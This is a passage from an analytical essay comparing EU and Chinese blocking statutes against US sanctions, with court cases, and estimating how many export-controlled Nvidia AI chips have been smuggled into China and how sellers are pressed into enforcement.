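Here q is the chance that local authorities or courts penalise compliance, and B is the cost if they do. Suppose a manufacturer earns €10 million from Iran and thinks that staying there carries a 5 percent chance of losing American business worth €2 billion. If we ignore conscience and reputation, the expected cost of staying is €100 million. In Germany the maximum fine under the EU statute is €500,000. Even if that fine were certain, leaving would cost only €10.5 million, so the manufacturer would still leave. It would stay only if the expected local penalty, qB, exceeded €90 million.

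### The Sensor case

European courts resisted American trade rules before the EU had a statute. In June 1982 President Reagan extended US export controls to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to hinder construction of a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company whose ultimate parent was in Houston, had agreed to supply a French company with 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for the Soviet Union. Sensor said that the embargo prevented delivery, and the French company sued in The Hague.

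The court found that international law gave the United States no ground for regulating the sale. The United States could not rely on Sensor's nationality, because a 1956 treaty between the two countries treated a company formed under Dutch law as Dutch, whoever owned it. The court also found no sufficient threat to American security and no direct harmful effects in the United States. It ordered Sensor to deliver by mid-October or pay a penalty for each day of delay.

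Ordinary contract law was enough for this result, because the buyer had a contract and the Dutch court did not accept the American embargo as an excuse. The order also let Sensor show Washington that a court had left it no choice. But Reagan lifted the pipeline controls in November 1982 after European governments protested, so the case is weak evidence of how a subsidiary would fare if neither side gave way.

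### Europe's statute and the exit from Iran

The EU adopted its statute in November 1996, after the United States threatened foreigners who invested in Iranian or Libyan oil or used property that Cuba had confiscated from Americans. People and companies in the EU may not comply with the foreign laws listed in the statute, directly or through a subsidiary, and must tell the Commission within 30 days if those laws affect their interests. They can recover losses caused by those laws, and European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on them. Each member state sets its own penalties.

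The United States and the EU at first settled the conflict politically. The French oil company Total signed a $2 billion contract in 1997 to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field. In May 1998 the United States waived sanctions on the project as part of a wider understanding with the EU. The statute may have strengthened Europe's position in those talks, but the EU had also started a case at the World Trade Organization, so it is unclear how much the statute contributed.

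Twenty years later Total had another contract at South Pars when President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and began restoring sanctions. This time the United States offered no waiver. The EU added the sanctions to the annex of its blocking statute, which forbade EU companies to comply with them from 7 August. That day the carmaker Daimler said it had suspended its activities in Iran, and openly referred to the sanctions. By the end of the month Total had left its project. Peugeot, Siemens and the shipping company Maersk also stopped or wound down their Iranian business. EU trade with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

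Total had explained in May that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, Americans held more than 30 percent of its shares, and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian contract. No fine a European government could realistically impose would have outweighed that difference.

The governments also showed little wish to impose fines. They had objected to the American sanctions because they hurt European companies, and fining those companies would have hurt them again. No fine against any of the large companies that left Iran became public. Even the EU's lender, the European Investment Bank, resisted the Commission's plan for it to finance projects in Iran, because it raises much of its money on international markets and feared losing access to them.

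In 2007, in a rare case of enforcement, Austria opened proceedings under the statute against the Austrian bank BAWAG, which had closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers before its sale to American investors. Austria dropped the proceedings after BAWAG obtained American permission and reopened the accounts. The statute worked in this case partly because the American government was willing to make an exception for a few accounts.

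### Who has to prove the reason?

A company that wants to obey American sanctions can keep quiet about its motive. The EU's Court of Justice made this somewhat harder in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet lines to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, for about €2,000 a month. The United States put the bank back on its sanctions list on 5 November 2018. Eleven days later Telekom cancelled the contracts with immediate effect, although the bank had paid its bills. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

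The court held that the statute applied even though no American authority had ordered Telekom to cancel. A company does not normally have to give a reason for ending a contract. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another reason. Otherwise the customer would have to prove why the company ended the contract, without access to its records.

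The ruling also limited what the customer could win. A German court could treat the cancellation as void, but first had to weigh the loss that Telekom would probably suffer if it had to keep serving the bank. It could also take into account that Telekom had not asked the Commission for an exemption. Weighing the loss protects companies from ruin, but it also tends to weaken the statute against companies with the most to lose in America, which are the ones most likely to give in to American threats.

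Exemptions can have a similar effect. The Commission allowed Clearstream, a German company that holds securities for investors, to comply with American sanctions against IFIC, an Iranian-owned investor in Germany. IFIC challenged the exemption and lost in the EU's General Court in 2023. The Commission did not have to hear IFIC before granting the exemption.

The shift in the burden of proof mainly helps a customer whose contract was suddenly cancelled and who can pay for a lawsuit. It does not help an Iranian company whose inquiries European suppliers never answer, and the statute cannot force a bank to lend or an oil company to invest.

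### China's laws, from 2021 to 2026

China's commerce ministry issued its blocking rules in January 2021. They cover foreign measures that stop Chinese people and companies from trading normally with a third country, as American secondary sanctions do. The procedure resembles the European one. Companies have 30 days to report such a measure, the ministry may then issue a prohibition order, and companies can apply for exemptions, according to a digest of Caixin's commentary *Inside China's Evolving Anti-Sanctions Playbook* (2026).

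The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. It lets the government retaliate against foreigners with visa bans and asset freezes, and lets Chinese people and companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against China. Regulations of March 2025 added limits on data transfers, bans on leaving the country and seizure of intellectual property, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026).

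Two months later the law became relevant to AI. BIS had announced that using certain Huawei Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* reports that BIS later removed those words but kept guidance presuming that several Huawei chips were the product of a violation. Anyone who knowingly used them could then be liable, even in a country where the chips were legal. China's warning, which named the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, came on 21 May, after BIS had softened its announcement, so it does not explain that change. A cloud company in a third country that removed its Ascend chips to satisfy BIS therefore risked a lawsuit or penalties in China.

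On 13 April 2026 China published State Council Decree 835, which covers improper extraterritorial measures of any kind, not only those concerning sanctions or trade with third countries. According to the law firm Reed Smith, officials consider factors such as whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct and whether the measure harms China's interests. Once officials announce that they find a measure improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Chinese citizens and organisations harmed by someone's compliance with the measure can sue.

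CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, explains that the government can penalize a company only if it breaches a prohibition order addressed to it. Officials can summon the company and tell it to change course before they send the order. Penalties include fines and restrictions on the company's trade, data transfers and employees' travel. The company can also apply for consent to obey the foreign measure within set limits. A company with a good excuse therefore has several chances to explain itself to the government, but a customer can sue it in the meantime.

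Foreigners who promote or take part in a blocked measure can be put on a Malicious Entity List. Officials can then freeze their property in China, refuse them visas or forbid people in China to deal with them, and can apply the same penalties to organisations those foreigners control. According to the CTILS commentary, the list will probably contain mostly politicians, think tanks and advisers, not ordinary companies, though nothing in the list of penalties requires this.

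The first prohibition order, issued on 2 May 2026 to protect Hengli and four other refineries, used the 2021 rules rather than Decree 835. Debevoise reads this choice as a sign of restraint, because Decree 835 arguably reaches further abroad. A more mundane explanation is that the decree itself leaves cases about trade with third countries to the older rules in the first instance.

Two weeks later the Ministry of Justice used Decree 835 against an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. It ruled that the EU's methods were improper extraterritorial jurisdiction and forbade anyone to assist with them. The Commission was examining whether Chinese subsidies gave Nuctech an unfair advantage in Europe, and had reportedly demanded extensive information from Chinese banks. In January 2025 China's commerce ministry had described such investigations as barriers to trade and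 investment, as Debevoise notes. On 19 August the Ministry of Justice made a similar finding about an EU inquiry into the retailer JD.com, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

The Nuctech finding extends blocking well beyond sanctions, because the EU had not banned anything when China acted and was only asking questions. Decree 835 could therefore obstruct a foreign AI regulator that needs records from a Chinese developer. If China announced a finding against an American chip rule, an employee in China who told BIS about a smuggled server might also break Chinese law by helping to carry out a blocked measure, even if the smuggling itself did not.

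### Hikvision's cameras

Chinese companies can sue without waiting for a ministry to act. Morrison Foerster's *China’s Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) describes a lawsuit over cargo made by Hikvision, one of the world's largest surveillance camera makers. Hikvision is on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, so suppliers need a licence to send it goods covered by US export regulations. Hikvision's Hong Kong subsidiary was not subject to those controls.

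In October 2022 the subsidiary hired the Singapore arm of the shipping company Ocean Network Express to carry Hikvision equipment to Panama. Under the shipping documents, Singapore law governed the contract, the Singapore High Court would hear disputes, and the carrier could return the cargo if the shipment involved risks or adverse consequences. While the ship was at sea, the subsidiary told the carrier that Hikvision's products were not subject to US export controls.

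The cargo reached Panama in November, and the carrier asked who would ultimately use the equipment and where. The subsidiary answered that some of it was going to Venezuela and Nicaragua, and refused to say more. The carrier's compliance staff considered the shipment too risky because Hikvision was on the Entity List, both countries were high-risk under American sanctions, and the staff could not check the users. In June 2023 the carrier sent everything back to Shanghai. The subsidiary refused to take the cargo, and in October it sued the carrier there for the full value.

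The Shanghai Maritime Court awarded that value plus interest. It held that the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law applied even if the parties had validly chosen Singapore law, and that obeying American export controls did not excuse breaking the contract. The Chinese law also protected the Hong Kong subsidiary, although the United States had blacklisted only its parent and the parent was not a party to the contract. China's Supreme People's Court published the decision in June 2026, which makes it an important guide for other judges.

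The carrier may have done more than American rules required. The Entity List restricts what others send to Hikvision, and these goods were coming from Hikvision, so the listing probably did not forbid the voyage. The destinations gave more reason for concern, and a careful carrier would have wanted the answers that its customer refused to give. But the court treated the return as carrying out American controls against a Chinese company. For a carrier that visits Chinese ports, questioning a suspicious shipment and acting when the customer doesn't answer can now be expensive.

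Earlier and later lawsuits support the same conclusion, though few have reached judgment. In 2024 a Chinese marine engineering company had a foreign vessel arrested and obtained a settlement of about 86 million yuan within 39 days, according to Caixin. In early 2026 the Chinese energy company Haiyue sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks over about $40 million. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) explains that Haiyue had sent the money through the banks to a Hong Kong oil trader in July 2023, but it never arrived. The United States sanctioned the trader in February 2024, and the banks then reported that they had frozen the money or released it to the US Treasury. Both of Haiyue's lawsuits are pending. If Haiyue wins, the subsidiaries will have to pay for actions that American law probably required their parent banks to take.

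### What companies did after the refinery order

There is little public evidence of how companies responded to the May 2026 order, and much of it comes from anonymous sources. It suggests that large companies avoided the refineries.

Just before the order, China's financial regulator had told the largest banks to stop making new loans to the five refineries, though not to call in existing ones. Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners* reports that it gave the instruction orally before the 1 May holiday. The commerce ministry then publicly forbade compliance with the same sanctions. It is not known whether the regulator later withdrew its advice. A bank facing both the public order and the regulator's private advice would probably have paid more attention to the regulator, which supervises it every day.

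S&P Global (2026) reported on 4 May that people in the industry expected any Chinese bank with international business to keep avoiding Iranian transactions. The small local banks that usually handled these payments charged high fees. Other refineries were setting up new companies and bank accounts in case the United States sanctioned them too. These predictions and preparations were reported two days after the order, so they are weak evidence of what the banks later did.

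A supplier's or customer's conduct is easier to see when a long contract ends. Howe and Chen (2026) reported that Wanhua Chemical, a large Chinese company, had suspended an agreement to buy benzene from Hengli, but they do not say whether it did so before or after the order. If Wanhua suspended the agreement after the order, or kept it suspended, because of the sanctions, it may have broken Chinese law. Hengli was also about to close its Singapore trading arm, which had employed about 100 people. Hengli's refinery kept working, since it sells mostly within China and buys oil in yuan.

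Hengli denies having bought Iranian oil, but Reuters reported that it was now looking only for oil that was not under sanctions, and had bought at least two million barrels from West Africa. S&P Global's *Chinese independent refineries return to crude market as prices fall* (2026) reports that by July Hengli had moved away from Iranian crude in the hope of getting off the American list. The order may have protected Hengli from Chinese companies that wanted to stop dealing with it, but it could not restore the foreign business Hengli had lost.

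There is even less evidence about carriers. The Hikvision judgment became widely known only in June, and the ship in that case had sailed more than three years earlier. Nobody has published figures on how many shipments carriers refuse for fear of US export controls, so it is impossible to tell whether they refuse fewer now. Foreign companies in general have become more cautious but are likely to stay in China, according to ABC News' *Foreign executives' concerns grow over China as US warns of risks* (2026). Caution could mean ignoring American rules more often or taking fewer Chinese customers.

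A useful test would compare Chinese banks' lending to the five refineries with their lending to similar US-sanctioned refineries that the order did not cover. At least two exist, sanctioned in 2020 and 2022, though both are small and have had years to adjust.

The blocking order may have had more effect on the US government than on the banks. China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against Washington’s Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that in August the United States named companies in Hong Kong and mainland China in its campaign against Iran, but no large Chinese bank, and that China threatened to retaliate if it went further. But the United States had good reasons to hold back even without the order, because the two presidents were due to meet a month later and cutting off a major Chinese bank would have disrupted a great deal of American trade.

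### Europe and China compared

China's 2021 rules do not state the size of any fine, so on paper its fines are not clearly heavier than Europe's. The larger threat is exclusion from the Chinese market and travel bans on staff, which can cost a multinational far more than Germany's €500,000. Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026) quotes a survey in which 95 percent of American companies called their Chinese operations important to their global competitiveness. In the model, B can be as large as F for such a company. An American bank's branch in Shanghai has something to lose on both sides, which was hardly true of Total in 2018.

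Both systems allow private lawsuits, but claimants in China seem to have better prospects. Bank Melli had to win an argument about motive, and the court then had to consider whether the remedy would hurt Telekom too much. In the Hikvision case, the carrier had recorded its motive in its own compliance procedure, and there is no sign that the court weighed how defying the United States might have harmed the carrier. Future defendants will learn to write less down, which could make motive harder to prove. The comparison also rests on very few judgments, and the Chinese authorities choose which ones to publicise.

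China and Europe differ less in their willingness to enforce these laws than China's public statements suggest. China has used Decree 835 twice within about four months of adopting it, and its courts accept cases against powerful foreign banks. European governments have been far less active. Yet when enforcement would hurt its own large banks, China hesitates much as Europe did. Bloomberg's *China's unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) reports that before May 2026, Beijing denounced American sanctions in public but quietly let its biggest companies obey them. No penalty for breaching the refinery order seems to have become public. China is thus more willing than Europe to penalize foreigners for complying with foreign rules, but there is little evidence that it is more willing to punish its own companies.

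### Sovereignty, and who pays for defending it

Defenders of blocking statutes argue that a government gives up part of its authority over its own territory when it lets foreign sanctions determine whom its companies trade with, because its voters or rulers never accepted those sanctions. A statute also gives companies a respectable reason to refuse foreign demands and gives diplomats something to bargain with. China's commerce ministry calls its measures defensive and blames American restrictions for the risks that companies face. Ji Wenhua, a law professor who has advised the ministry, told readers of a state newspaper that the refinery order was meant only to cancel the sanctions' legal effect inside China.

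The Hikvision judgment fits this defence less well. A Chinese court applied Chinese law to a contract between a Singapore carrier and a Hong Kong company for a voyage to Panama, even though the parties had chosen a different law. One can reply that the goods were Chinese, that they ended up in Shanghai and that the American measure targeted a Chinese company. The United States claims similar connections when it applies its rules to American chips abroad. Decree 835 also asserts China's right to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China. So the dispute is partly about which connections justify regulating conduct abroad, and each government tends to accept the ones it relies on itself.

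The main objection to blocking statutes is that they punish companies for a dispute between states. An American advisory of 30 November 2026, quoted in China Money Network's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Heightened China Business Risks* (2026), complained that American companies "should not have to choose" between obeying US law and protecting their staff and investments in China. The complaint is fair, but US secondary sanctions deliberately put Chinese and European companies in the same position. If it is wrong to punish companies for their governments' foreign policy, the objection applies to these sanctions as well as to the blocking statutes that respond to them.

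The objection is strongest when a company could not obey both laws and did not gain from its choice. Haiyue's banks may be an example, if they froze only the money that American law required them to freeze. The objection is weaker when a company uses sanctions as an excuse to drop an unprofitable contract. Officials can use exemptions to separate these cases, if they grant them quickly and by known criteria. Exemptions also weaken the statute, because the companies under the heaviest foreign pressure have the best claim to one. A government that wants its companies to resist could compensate them for what they lose abroad, but the cost might be enormous for a large bank.

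A blocking order is also poor evidence of local legitimacy. Hengli's search for lawful oil shows that even a company that an order protects may care more about getting off the list than about the principle.

China could next forbid companies from complying with American chip controls. On 17 November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new US rule on advanced chips "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He did not announce a blocking order. If China issued one, a data centre in Malaysia that turned away a Chinese customer to comply with BIS rules could be sued in China. Whether the lawsuit mattered to the data centre would depend on what it owned or sold there.

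## AI chip exports to China: illegal to send, legal to buy

Chinese law allows companies to buy the restricted chips that American law forbids anyone to send them. China has not issued a blocking order against the American controls, and companies that want the chips have not needed one, because buying them is already legal. The chip trade is therefore the closest available test of how an AI rule works in a country that does not share it.

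### What each country's law forbids

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rule a year later. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, developed a weaker chip for China, the H20, but in April 2025 the department required a licence for that too. Nvidia's much stronger Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, have always needed one (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

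Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a detailed estimate of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells a Blackwell server to a local company may breach American law on in-country transfers without committing a crime in China.

Buying the chips is legal in China, but people in the trade can break Chinese law in other ways. *倒卖B300*, an account of the Shenzhen market in the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), warns that brokers face legal risks in China as well as in the United States. An importer who lies to Chinese customs or evades import tax commits an offence whatever the goods are, and so does a broker who takes a deposit for a server that does not exist. Server owners also worry that somebody will report them, so they deal with strangers through intermediaries.

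### An open market

Controlled chips are easy to find for sale in China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by a Washington think tank, describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for them. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards averaged about 400. Together the listings implied that sellers held around 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip before Blackwell, in December 2024. CNAS considers these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

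Earlier that year, The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors advertising Nvidia chips. According to Semafor, buyers could usually get the chips within weeks, and a server with eight of them cost around $300,000. The Journal found a Chinese student who had carried six chips past customs officers in Singapore for $600. He told the paper he was glad "to do something for my country" and to earn some extra money.

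In the model used earlier, M, the moral burden of breaking a rule, seems to have been negative for this student. He is only one courier, and he may have cited patriotism because it sounds better in a newspaper than earning $600. But he evidently expected the explanation to reflect well on him, which suggests he did not think the people around him would condemn what he had done.

Chinese public institutions have recorded their purchases of restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched government records and found that universities and research institutes had acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The number of chips is tiny, partly because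 C4ADS counted only those that a document explicitly mentioned.

Some Chinese companies borrow against the chips. Stan writes that Bloomberg reporters found loan documents these companies had submitted to regulators. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a rack of Blackwell chips to secure a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) from a Shanghai bank, and the papers included the rack's serial number. Another, Shanghai Kezhan, described a Blackwell server at the same data centre when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. A lender accepts a machine as security only if it expects to be able to seize and resell it, so the bank presumably regarded the rack as ordinary property.

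This openness helps investigators abroad. The reporters looked up the serial number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. Three days after Bloomberg's article, Gigabyte announced that it had traced the hardware to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Local legality can therefore lower p, the chance of detection, because Chinese police do not look for the chips, but it can also raise p, because people with nothing to hide from their own police leave records that foreigners can read. The risk falls mainly on suppliers and middlemen outside China.

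The factory price of a B300 server is about $550,000, according to 财经杂志. Dealers in Shenzhen asked 5.5 to 7 million yuan for one in April 2026, over 15 million in September and over 17 million, or about $2.5 million, by 10 October. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports a price of $3 million in early December, when Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300s and buyers were turning to older chips.

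Reports disagree about the markup. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices five to six times the American price, while The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China's grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026) reports "more than double". They may be comparing against different American prices, since a small customer pays more than a large one. Asking prices also overstate what buyers pay if few deals go through.

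The Caijing article suggests that many deals fail. People who used to run restaurants, sell gold or mine bitcoin have become B300 brokers. One of them heard that a server owner was staying at a Shenzhen hotel, went there and found 40 or 50 people waiting, all of them middlemen. After two months he had not completed a sale.

### Estimating how many chips got through

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, by tracking chips that left legitimate supply chains and by looking at sales in China. It gives the result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power, because a single B200 has more computing power than two H100s.

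Epoch's diversion estimate starts with a database of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of that. Epoch lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undiscovered diversion. It assumes that about 25 percent of diversion has been discovered, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote puts the top of the range at 60. The assumption draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

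The estimate depends heavily on that percentage, as a simplified calculation shows. In Epoch's model, between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers reached China, as did between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the middle of both ranges and adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 0.8, Epoch's allowance for inaccurate reports, leaves about 152,000. If that is 25 percent of the true amount, the total is about 610,000. The total rises to about 1.5 million at 10 percent and falls to 190,000 at 80 percent. Epoch's own simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random, has a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

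The resale estimate uses a different sum:

chips sold in a year = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through vendors

Epoch assumed that 38 to 150 vendors each sold about 200 to 12,000 smuggled chips in 2024, and that these vendors handled around 82 percent of smuggled chips, with end users arranging the rest themselves. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,570 chips each would sell about 118,000 chips, which implies a total of about 144,000 smuggled chips. The full model gives a higher total because it allows for a few very large sellers. Its median estimate for smuggling through the end of 2025 is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

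Researchers can use this second method only because Chinese law does not penalize the sellers. A vendor who needs customers and has no reason to fear the local police will advertise, talk to reporters and say how much he sells. The Journal's reporters spoke to 25 distributors, and New York Times reporters to 11. But sellers can also exaggerate their sales, and if 40 brokers offer the same server, counting vendors or listings counts it 40 times. Epoch limits this double counting by using reported transaction sizes as well as vendor numbers, though it still has to assume that each vendor's sales are separate.

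Epoch averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to diversion, and got a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is nearer to the resale figure despite the weighting because both models sometimes produce very large totals, and a large total from either one pulls up the average. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods tend to make different mistakes. However, they share some evidence, including five small cases that appear both in the diversion database and on the resale side.

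At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. That is about as much as the American company xAI had at the time.

CNAS had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's estimate for that year is 169,000. The gap is wider in computing power, with 103,000 H100-equivalents for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch, because Epoch assumes a larger share of the chips were newer models. A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 when added to CNAS's figure for 2024.

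These estimates agree quite well, but they are not independent. Zakaria built on CNAS's work, Epoch adopted CNAS's assumptions about vendors, and all three rely on mostly the same newspaper investigations. The true figure could be half or twice Epoch's median and still be compatible with all of them.

### A $3.2 billion gap in the trade figures

Customs statistics are a more independent source. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which leaves $3.2 billion unexplained.

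Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction because the importer and the exporter face different laws. A Chinese importer can declare a server truthfully, but the exporter has reason to hide it from American investigators, the supplier and, since Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025, Malaysian customs. The Caijing article describes brokers who look for B300 owners in public customs and tax records, which would work only if some importers declared the goods. Malaysian officers have also caught exporters disguising shipments, as the gap suggests. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit that were leaving for another Asian destination as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

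Trading partners' figures rarely match exactly, though, and these might differ for several innocent reasons. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values leave them out. If freight and insurance add 5 percent, Malaysia's $0.6 billion becomes $0.63 billion. Some goods also leave in one year and arrive in the next, but servers sent by air take only days, so this can explain very little of the gap over two years.

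Resale markups could explain more of the gap. If a Malaysian company exports a server for $300,000 and a middleman resells it before it reaches Chinese customs, the importer may declare $600,000 for the same machine. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Doubling Malaysia's figure to $1.2 billion still leaves a gap of $2.6 billion.

The rules on origin are a more serious problem. Customs offices generally record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the destination the exporter knows about. Suppose a factory in Penang sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who later sells it to a customer in Shanghai. China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, even though nobody has lied. One could test this explanation by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to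 Hong Kong and Singapore are large enough to fill the gap. The same rules can also hide smuggling. If a smuggler takes a Taiwanese-made server through Malaysia and the Chinese importer declares its origin correctly, China records an import from Taiwan, which adds nothing to the gap.

The two countries might also classify the same machine differently, since it can be unclear whether an incomplete server is a server or a set of parts. Comparing total trade in all computer products would correct for that. But it would also hide cases where smugglers misdescribe servers as components, so if the gap disappeared, that would not prove that the traders were honest.

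Even if the missing exports are real, the figures do not show which chips the servers contained, and many servers contain none that the United States restricts. The most informative check would be to compare the gap for servers with the gap for goods that nobody has a reason to smuggle, such as office printers, and to look at the years before October 2022. If the two countries' figures always differed by a factor of six, the cause is probably statistical. If the gap opened only when the controls tightened and restricted chips became plentiful, smuggling is by far the most likely cause.

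The size of the gap is at least compatible with Epoch's total. The alleged Supermicro diversion implies a price of about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 90,000 at twice the price. Malaysia would account for between 14 and 27 percent of Epoch's median.

### Sellers as enforcers

American agents cannot inspect data centres in China, so they rely on the companies that make and sell the hardware for much of the enforcement. These companies have a lot to lose in the United States, and they know who ordered each machine. The two largest cases in Epoch's database show how this can fail.

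Supermicro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors have charged several of its employees, and authorities have arrested an executive, over $2.5 billion worth of servers that allegedly went to an intermediary. According to Epoch AI, the indictment specifies that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the intermediary could not have stored or used the quantities it bought, and that most of the servers it ordered for the defendants went to China. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

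If the allegations are true, the largest known diversion depended on people inside a company whose home country treats the conduct as a serious crime. That is a reason not to attribute all the leakage to the difference between American and Chinese law. The home country's law did not prevent these sales, although it allowed prosecutors to bring charges afterwards.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg, cited by Epoch AI, found that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may still have been in boxes. C4ADS adds that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed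 has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips.

Bloomberg located the pledged Blackwell rack in a data centre with links to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. But nobody has established how the rack got there, and Shuoyao describes its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation.

When the US Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had previously been less willing to concede this, and CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* compares his earlier statements with the new ones.

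Huang placed the blame far down the supply chain, on "our customers' customers' customer", according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. But Nvidia staff who tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments got the impression that it did not want them to look in every box, and Nvidia's general counsel then stopped sales to Megaspeed.

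In the carefully worded *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not supplied restricted chips to any buyer that "it believed" was sending them on to China or would do so. American export law covers more than actual belief, because it also treats deliberately ignoring the signs as knowledge. What Nvidia was told therefore matters, and *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned the company about Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

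*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accusing Huang of having spent years increasing Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. Huang denies that the company broke the law. Either way, Nvidia has a conflict of interest, because a supplier earns as much from a server that a customer diverts as from one that stays where it should, at least until the diversion is discovered. Huang also conceded that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about a personal relationship with Alice Huang, whose company was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's products.

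Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia was holding cloud companies abroad to a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. American law still generally allowed those companies to rent chips to Chinese customers, so Nvidia was over-complying, like the banks that drop lawful customers. The quota came as pressure on Nvidia was growing, and shortly before the government's own rule on remote access.

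The government's enforcement budget is small compared with the smuggling trade. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. CNAS recommends rewards for whistleblowers and software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China. The software would depend less than the rewards on whether people agree with the rule, but buyers would have to accept chips that can reveal their location.

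### When Beijing objects as well

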